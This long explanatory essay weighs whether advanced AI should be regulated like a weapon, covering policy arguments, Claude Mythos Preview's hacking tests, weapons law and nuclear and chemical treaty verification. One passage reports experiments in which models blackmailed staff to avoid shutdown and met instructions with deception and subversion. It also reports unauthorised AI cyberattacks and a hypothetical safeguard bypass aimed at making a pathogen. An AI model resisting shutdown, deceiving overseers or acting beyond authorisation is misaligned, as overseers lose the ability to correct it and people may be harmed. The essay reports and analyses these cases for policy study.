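# Can regulation control advanced AI, and should AI be treated like a weapon?

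## What is the dispute about?

AI regulation consists of the laws, official tests and government orders that states use to try to limit the harm AI systems do. There is still little of it for the most capable systems, and people disagree about what it should look like. Some argue that AI is becoming as dangerous as a weapon and that governments should regulate it like one. Others argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that regulation will either fail or give governments too much power.

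Two writers set out versions of these positions in March 2026, in response to a quarrel between the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, which could force defence contractors to keep Claude out of their military work.

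Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, responded with *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argued that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, will soon be more dangerous than any gun, and that companies are giving the whole public access to them without licences or monitoring. American law stops citizens from owning nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns, and Smith saw no good reason to treat a stronger weapon more leniently.

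In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, which Smith had endorsed. Patel wrote that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, with thousands of uses across the economy. Free societies restricted the weapons that industry made possible, and Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI and leave the technology in private hands.

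### Four separate claims

People who argue over whether AI is "like a weapon" are often arguing about four claims at once:

- AI can do as much harm as a weapon.
- The law should treat it as a weapon.
- Regulation can prevent the harm.
- The state should own or command the technology.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the next. On the step from harm to law, Smith concedes that a driver can commit mass murder with a car, and that the public may own cars anyway, because controlling them like guns would wreck the economy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons in a similar way about AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence, yet chose cars, aircraft and drugs as the best comparison for regulating them. Amodei added that the most powerful systems may later resemble "weaponizable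 nuclear materials" and would then need stricter rules. Even one person's answer can depend on which body of law is in question. In the same essay's section on foreign policy, Amodei compares AI with nuclear weapons and asks for tighter export controls on chips.

People can also want strict law without believing that it will work. Someone might support a ban on private possession of a model that could design a pathogen, and still expect the ban to fail once thousands of people had downloaded a copy. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, writes in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain such models after their release.

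State ownership would go further still. Patel grants that regulation could help with a real coordination problem, since safety measures slow a company down and each company has reason to skimp on them unless its rivals adopt them too. Patel still thinks a government takeover would be a terrible idea, and fears that officials would use even an ordinary AI regulator to punish companies that displeased them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model but thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full charge of AI. Thompson argues, and Smith agrees, that a company with a weapon strong enough to rival the army would be a rival to the government. This argument for state command does not depend on preventing accidents or terrorism, so one could accept it and still expect the government to handle the technology no more safely than the company did.

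Tests of what AI models can do are evidence about the harm they could cause, and the history of weapons treaties is evidence about whether rules can prevent that harm. Neither is enough to decide who should own a model.

### The technology and its dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it through a long computation that adjusts a vast set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, so they can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some customers, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,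 put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will also appear in a freely downloadable model within about a year.

Safeguards are measures a developer builds into or around a model to prevent harmful use or behaviour. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Developers now combine these measures because any one may fail, but according to the same update, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. An open-weight model is easier to attack because the user holds the weights and can retrain them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of the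 risk as irreversible.

The debate is mostly about two dangers. One is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct the systems.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) describes a narrower scenario, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It also distinguishes active loss of control,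 in which the systems work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which they do not. Active loss of control overlaps with misuse when somebody has designed or instructed the system to undermine oversight.

The difference between misuse and loss of control affects how rules should be designed. An outsider who wants to misuse a model needs access to it, so a rule that applies at release can help. But a developer could lose control of a model on its own servers before release, when such a rule would not yet apply.

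### The main kinds of rule

Transparency rules are the mildest kind of regulation. They require developers to publish or report what they do about risk, but don't let the government stop them. Amodei lists three such state laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

Testing goes further, because someone other than the developer examines the model for dangerous abilities. It can be voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order expressly rules out any intention to create a mandatory licensing scheme, according to the law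 firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The order avoids licensing, which forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an authority approves it. Amodei's own proposal comes close to licensing. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation used in training) for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Whether this amounts to licensing depends on whether a developer must wait for approval or can release a model unless the government blocks it.

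Liability makes a developer pay for harm after its model causes it, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. This incentive is weaker for the worst outcomes, because no company can pay more than it owns.

An end-use ban is a law against harmful acts done with AI, rather than against building or releasing the model, so it restricts users but not developers. Patel favours this approach and gives cyberattacks as the example.

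Prohibition, the strictest category, forbids building a certain kind of system. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed the same month, the term refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord is a voluntary promise, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and it fits none of the categories above.

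Governments can also use laws they wrote for other purposes, such as export controls, which require government permission to send sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied an export control to two of Anthropic's models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the turn in the debate

By late 2026, frontier models solve complex, multi-step problems without help and write much of the code at the companies that make them. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by Broadband Breakfast, recalls that two years earlier the public knew AI mainly as a tool for research and pictures. It also reports that models have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised. OpenAI's models were among those that broke into outside systems, and Basu cites a New York Times report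 that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

The debate had begun to shift in the spring, before most of this was public. On April 7 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of the flaws without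 human steering.

These are a company's statements about its own product, though the maintainers of all three programs have since patched the flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

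The simulated network was an easy target in some respects, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but a newer version of Mythos later passed it in three of ten attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

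Before April, anyone warning of catastrophic misuse had to argue largely from what a future model might do. Smith had relied on an imagined teenager with a grudge and a mail-order virus, and admitted that nobody had yet used an agent as a weapon. Now they could point to a model with a working ability to attack, and to a list of repaired flaws. But this evidence did not fully support either side in the March exchange. Anthropic attributed the model's skill at attack to its general skill at coding and reasoning. That is what one would expect if AI resembles industry more than a bomb, and it makes it hard to ban the weapon while keeping the tool. The ability is also dual-use, because defenders need to find the same flaws to fix them. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June the companies and organisations with access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

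The episode showed that the developer decided who could use the model. Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview generally and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. That was a cautious choice, but a less careful developer with a similar model might choose differently. Amodei cited the model as a symbol of how the evidence had changed, and moved from supporting transparency laws to asking for binding tests. Officials in Washington had been arguing about models' cyber abilities for months by the time Trump signed the June order, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

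### Events of 2026

- March: Smith and Patel publish their essays on the quarrel between Anthropic and the Department of War.
- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- June 2: Trump signs the executive order on voluntary early access to frontier models.
- June: Amodei calls for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.
- June 13: ABC News, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), reports that the company has withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls.
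- June 30: the Commerce Department lifts those controls, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- August 2: the European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act begin, on the timetable given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- September 23: Sanders unveils the bill to ban superintelligence.
- September 29: six companies sign the White House accord.
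- November 25: leading Democrats demand new restrictions after reports of safety alarms inside AI companies, writes Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.
- December 4: the Associated Press describes the Democrats' plans for AI in the Congress they will control from 2027.

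## Is AI a weapon?

Smith's Noahpinion essay contains two arguments. The first, which Thompson also makes, is that the state must keep its monopoly on force. The second is about public safety and would apply even if every AI company obeyed the government.

The safety argument starts from the limits states put on private arms, which are stricter for more destructive weapons. AI used to fall outside this scheme because, although a chatbot could teach or persuade someone to do harm, a person still had to do it. AI agents can now carry out long tasks themselves, so Smith concludes that unrestricted access to them is like unrestricted access to arms.

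Smith builds on an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei reasoned that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that until now only a few highly trained people have had the ability. A model that taught a disturbed loner to make a pathogen would change that. Smith thinks this understates the danger, because an agent could also do the work itself. In his example, a teenager bypasses a coding agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal form of Covid with a long incubation period, then find a laboratory that will make the virus and post him a sample. Agents might also crash cars, turn industrial robots on people or send false warnings of attack to military units.

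The evidence on cyberattacks now largely supports Smith, since Mythos Preview completed its simulated break-in a month after he wrote. The biological example is weaker. Eric's agent needs a laboratory to accept the order, so a law requiring laboratories to screen their customers might stop him without restricting the agent. Someone who already has a bomb doesn't need that kind of cooperation, so the agent in this story is more like a skilled assistant than a weapon.

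Smith makes an exception for cars because they are too useful to control like guns, and this raises a larger difficulty. A tank has almost no peaceful use, so society loses very little by banning private tanks. The law therefore weighs destructive power against usefulness, and Smith accepts that agents promise enormous gains in productivity.

However, the exception does not support unrestricted access. A driver might kill dozens of people, whereas Smith fears that Eric could kill millions, and a benefit large enough to justify the first risk may not justify the second. Governments also license drivers, register vehicles and set safety standards for manufacturers. Smith compares agents with airliners as well. Few people appreciated the destructive power of airliners before September 11, 2001. After the attacks that day, governments screened passengers more strictly and strengthened cockpit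 doors, and the public went on flying. Both examples support regulating a useful but dangerous machine without treating it as a weapon.

### Patel's two replies

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel was mainly answering people who used the nuclear comparison to justify state control. They included Thompson and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that letting a start-up develop superintelligence was like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Patel first replied that AI resembles industrialisation more than a bomb. By Thompson's logic, a government could have requisitioned any factory during the industrial revolution.

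Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Between 1868 and 1938 the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss arms control. They agreed to limit exploding bullets, poison gas and submarines, but never tried to stop the spread of chemistry or engines. Some of these agreements failed, but for reasons other than difficulty in defining the weapons.

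That last point also shows where the comparison fails. A submarine and its engine are separate objects, so a state can restrict one without restricting the other. But the same model weights can help a bank write its software and help a thief break into it. A closer industrial parallel would be a factory that could switch from making tractors to making tanks at any customer's request. Lamberth and Scharre themselves observe that large general-purpose models have abilities that could help someone launch a cyber, chemical or biological attack.

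Patel's first reply therefore shows that restricting AI would have serious drawbacks, which is Smith's point about cars on a larger scale, but not that unrestricted access is safe.

Patel also argues that no company has a monopoly on the technology. The Pentagon could have contracted with any of about half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors, so it had little excuse for coercing the company. Patel concedes that the answer would change if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use its lead to take over the world. In that case, Patel says, the entity should not be a private company. The disagreement with Thompson is therefore about a forecast, since Patel expects many competitors at every stage of the supply chain.

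If the forecast is right, this is a good argument against seizing one company. But having many suppliers makes misuse harder to prevent. A customer refused by one company can go to another, so everyone's protection depends on the least careful supplier. Patel argues that even if the three leading companies refuse to help with government surveillance, another vendor will have a good enough model within about a year and be willing to sell it, so individual refusals cannot protect the public and the country needs laws. The same reasoning applies when the customer is a terrorist, which strengthens the case for common safety rules.

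Such rules would be harder to agree on and enforce with many suppliers. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A government that wanted to control nuclear weapons mostly had to deal with other governments.

### What the law counts as a weapon

Smith calls something a weapon if it can do enough damage. International law and American export law use narrower tests.

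Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The treaty does not define a weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports wide agreement that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which are acts of violence that injure people or destroy, capture or neutralise objects. Some states, including France, Germany and Japan, also count cyber operations that disable a network or delete data as attacks, so in their view software can be a weapon.

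Other equipment needs a review as a "means" of warfare if it directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in this category. They sift data to suggest people and buildings as targets, and humans make the final decisions. Software that only maps the battlefield does not count as a means of warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a weapon's legality depends on how soldiers will use it as well as on its design.

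The US Munitions List covers the "defense articles" that need a State Department licence for export. The department wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that these are items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage, along with firearms with an inherently military function. Most entries in *§ 121.1 The United States Munitions List* (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) are hardware, but some are software, such as programs that simulate the effects of weapons.

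An armed autonomous drone would qualify under both bodies of law. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome, which identifies incoming projectiles and fires interceptors at them, as a single weapon system because the steps from finding the target to engaging it are continuously linked. The same is true of a drone that picks and strikes its own targets. The Munitions List expressly covers armed aircraft, with or without a pilot, and control systems that let drones fly in swarms.

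A model tuned for attack is a less certain case. An army that acquired one to damage enemy networks would probably need to review it under Article 36. Buchan says that even a program that defends a state's own networks needs a new review once somebody modifies it to pursue attackers onto their networks. One entry on the Munitions List covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that exploits the electromagnetic spectrum. A model tuned for spying might fit that description, but one tuned to sabotage a power station would fit less well. Either would fall under the list if the government classified it for national security reasons.

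A general-purpose AI model would normally be neither a means of warfare nor an item on the US Munitions List. It is not a weapon when a company sells it as an office assistant, but an army that used the same model to choose targets would need to review it as a means of warfare. Many entries on the Munitions List apply only to "specially designed" items, and eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* excludes general-purpose software if documents from the time of its development prove that it was developed for general use.

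Officials have another way to control a general model, though. eCFR's *§ 120.3 Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* lets them add an article to the list if it gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, even if it has a civilian purpose. Under the eCFR procedure, they decide case by case, considering what the article can do and how other countries control it. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could arguably be added even though nobody designed it as a weapon.

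Lawyers have not settled whether an AI model is itself a defense article under ITAR, the U.S. arms export rules. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists this among the questions that keep recurring. Fortune (2026) reported that the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the Commerce Department and covered every foreign national, even those inside the United States. The State Department, not Commerce, administers ITAR. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the government did not publish the order, so its exact legal basis was unclear to outsiders.

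Neither label would achieve what Smith's argument requires. Article 36 binds states, so it would not stop a company from selling an agent to a teenager, and observers know of fewer than 20 states that conduct the reviews. The Munitions List governs exports, so it would not by itself stop an American from using a listed model at home.

### How AI compares with other technologies

Calling AI a weapon in law would therefore settle little about how to control it. The properties in the table below matter more.

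| | Frontier AI models | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Encryption | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | General | Mass destruction and deterrence | Poisoning people | Spreading disease | Keeping data secret | Transport and war |
| **Scarce inputs** | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few; industry uses many of the ingredients | Pathogen samples and skill | Almost none | Engines, factories and skilled workers |
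| **Ease of copying** | Very easy for anyone with the weights | Very hard | Moderate; each batch needs making | Easy for anyone with a live sample | Very easy | Hard |
| **Visibility** | Large data centres are visible; copies are not | Fairly high | Low; plants can look civilian | Low; a small laboratory may be enough | Very low | High |
| **Civilian value** | Very high | Little for bombs, high for reactors | Little for weapons, high for the chemical industry | None for weapons, high for research | Very high | Very high |
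| **Defensive value** | High, for example in repairing software | Deterrence | Low | Low, though research helps vaccines | Very high | High |
| **Can it act on its own?** | Yes, over long tasks | No | No | It spreads and mutates but cannot plan | No | Only as far as its software allows |

AI resembles different technologies at different stages. Training it is somewhat like building nuclear weapons, because both require scarce physical inputs. Lamberth and Scharre think chip controls could work even if some chips got past them, because a developer needs thousands to train a leading model.

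After training, a model is more like encryption software, because running it takes far less computing power than training it and copies spread quickly. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of GPT-3, a language model, and DALL·E, an image generator, appeared within 14 and 15 months, respectively. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but somebody leaked it on the forum 4chan. Training also takes less computing power over time. From 2012 to 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. A limit on chips therefore delays the spread of an ability but does not permanently stop it.

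AI also lacks a physical line between civilian and military use. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that are meant to keep those countries on the civilian side of that line. But the same AI model can help a chemist find a drug and help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so preventing misuse has to depend more on controlling who uses the model and for what.

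### A weapon has no aims

The last row of the table matters most because the other rows are mainly about keeping a dangerous thing away from the wrong people, which is most of the problem with a bomb. A guarded bomb may go off by accident, but it will not try to escape. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that rival countries need to find the equivalent for AI.

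A lock that lets only authorised people switch on an AI system would help against thieves and terrorists. But people can still lose control of the system after an authorised person has switched it on. If a model pursues a goal its holder did not intend and resists correction, it makes little difference that the holder is a respected company or an elected government. Moving the model from a company to an army would change who was responsible for the problem without solving it.

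Models have behaved this way in laboratory experiments. In a passage that Smith quotes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button, and other developers' models often did the same. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it responded to instructions from Anthropic's employees with deception and subversion. Because these situations were artificial, the experiments do not show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

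Smith cites these experiments to show that Eric could easily get around a model's safeguards, but they are better evidence of the other danger, because Claude worked against the people who were supposed to be in charge of it. Nobody had stolen the model, and no outsider was trying to misuse it. Rules modelled on gun control, such as background checks and licences for owners, do not address this danger.

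Biological weapons are the most like AI in this respect, because a pathogen can escape from a careful laboratory and spread without help. But it cannot plan its escape or hide what it is doing from laboratory staff.

Patel sees a benefit in machines that can act on their own judgment, which a bomb cannot do. In 1989, border guards in Berlin refused to shoot people crossing the Wall. Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it to his superiors. Patel hopes that AI systems with a robust sense of morality would likewise refuse terrible orders, but recognises that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". A government that wanted reliable weapons would regard such a refusal as a defect. A model able to refuse a bad order might also refuse a justified order to shut down.

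### The nuclear comparison

People compare AI with nuclear weapons to make different points, some about how bad the outcome could be and others about how powerful AI will become. In 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson and Smith's 2026 comparison was about power, and it depends on a forecast. Thompson grants that present models do not rival the American military, and Smith relies on the AI industry's expectation that future models will be at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb.

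Critics object to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wants to retire the analogy altogether, and complains that people blow AI out of proportion and see in it whatever suits their argument. He may be right about the debate, but he doesn't address how much harm AI could do. Klyman and Piliero object on more practical grounds that AI is cheaper, more widely available and easier to copy than nuclear weapons, so the methods that slowed the spread of the bomb will not work as well. They list ten differences between the two, including AI's resemblance to human intelligence, but omit the possibility that AI could act against its owner.

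Amodei uses different comparisons for different questions. He cites the Federal Aviation Administration as the model for the mandatory tests he wants now. He reserves the comparison with weaponizable nuclear materials for later systems that might threaten humanity as a whole. In a footnote, he gives severe biological risks as an example, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. On foreign policy, he compares AI to nuclear weapons because of the military advantage it could give. He says a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

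These positions are compatible. Aircraft are useful products that can kill people when something goes wrong, and they also help decide wars. A government can certify airliners for safety and still refuse to sell fighter jets to an enemy. But Thompson has found a tension in Amodei's view. If AI will shift the balance of power as nuclear weapons did, a government has reason to worry about who controls it at home as well as abroad. Amodei replies that both companies and governments need checks on their power, which is a reasonable aim but leaves open who would prevail in a conflict. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, because Anthropic could keep selling its products under rules like those for aircraft but might not be able to under rules like those for bombs.

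Timing is the more serious problem. Amodei thinks that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" may be only a year or two away, and that Congress can take several years to act. If both estimates are right, rules modeled on aircraft regulation could take effect when AI already looks more like nuclear materials. Amodei wants to lay the foundations for stricter measures now but does not specify what they would be. Anthropic's safety roadmap, which Patel quotes, suggests only that the right model for the most advanced systems may be "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to how governments treat software today.

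## What have treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons achieved?

States limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by tracking the material that bombs need. They ban chemical weapons and inspect the industry that could make them. They also ban biological weapons, but no agency checks that anyone obeys. Regulating AI like a weapon could therefore mean copying a system that has mostly worked or the biological weapons ban, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for almost two decades.

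### Nuclear weapons

The earliest and most ambitious plan came in June 1946, when the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

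The Soviet Union instead wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone set up inspections, and it would not give up its veto. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first. The talks stalled, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required much less of the great powers. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, those members could have civilian nuclear technology.

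In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

There are other reasons for this besides the treaty. Bombs are expensive, American promises of protection gave allies such as Japan less need for them, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop their programmes. But inspections probably helped, because they let a state show its neighbours that it was not building a bomb, which gave them less reason to start building one.

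### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA calls its inspection system "safeguards", which has nothing to do with the safeguards developers build into AI models. Its basic method is bookkeeping. A plant declares what it holds, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. For any period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

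The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant should match the amount in its records. In a plant that handles powders and liquids it rarely does, because of measurement errors and residue in the pipes, so inspectors must judge whether a gap is too big to be an accident. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. A state that wants to cheat can falsify its records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

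The IAEA's glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that bombs need) in highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into metal parts for a bomb, one to three months if it started with spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors visit more often where the time is shorter, so that they can detect a theft before anyone turns the material into a weapon.

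Funding also affects how much missing plutonium the IAEA's inspections are designed to detect. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the IAEA uses a figure of 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of funds. Its member states therefore treat the figure as a political matter, and a state might be able to divert enough plutonium for a bomb without taking 8 kg.

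Bookkeeping also can't reveal material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By about 2021, 136 states had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

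Better inspections could not have fixed other failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and inspectors there see only items covered by separate agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Syria stayed in the treaty while hiding its nuclear work. Israel bombed a building at Deir el-Zour in 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA judged that it had very likely been a reactor. The agency could not establish until September 2026 that Syria had failed to report a reactor under construction and a fuel plant, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). By then rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad, and the new government was helping the inspectors. It had also told them about a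 site where they found several tons of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria*.

Iran no longer lets inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It also has not let them see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared the same year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

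In its last estimate, dated June 13, 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kg. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

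### Chemical weapons

States had outlawed poison gas before the First World War, but only in projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the troops released the gas from canisters.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under its "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research. The type and amount must also suit that purpose, as explained in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body.

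A waterworks can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts chlorine in a bomb has made a chemical weapon. Factories can still use phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used as weapons in the First World War. The test of quantity matters because inspectors can't see intentions. A laboratory with a little ricin, a poison from castor beans, may well be doing research, but a barrel of it would be hard to justify on those grounds.

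The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which guide inspectors but do not define what a chemical weapon is (OPCW, 2019). One reason for using a purpose test instead is that a state cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the lists, but it was still a chemical weapon. Member states added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year.

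States must also make sure that private companies use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. Plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them and may be inspected. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, calls these rules the convention's "industry verification regime".

In July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that this completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which had totalled 72,304 tonnes. Eight states had declared stockpiles, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention had 193 members, and only four countries remained outside it.

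The Chemical Weapons Convention was less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed about 1,400 people, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Assad's forces attacked civilians again, with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and with chlorine in Douma in 2018.

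Since 2014, OPCW inspectors had been unable to confirm that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. In May 2026, with the new government's help, they found a large amount of undeclared weapons and material, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, as reported in the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria has since destroyed at least 42 bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

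The inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration, but they could not settle the matter while Assad was in power. In 2021 the convention's members penalized Syria for gassing civilians, but only by suspending its voting rights.

### Biological weapons

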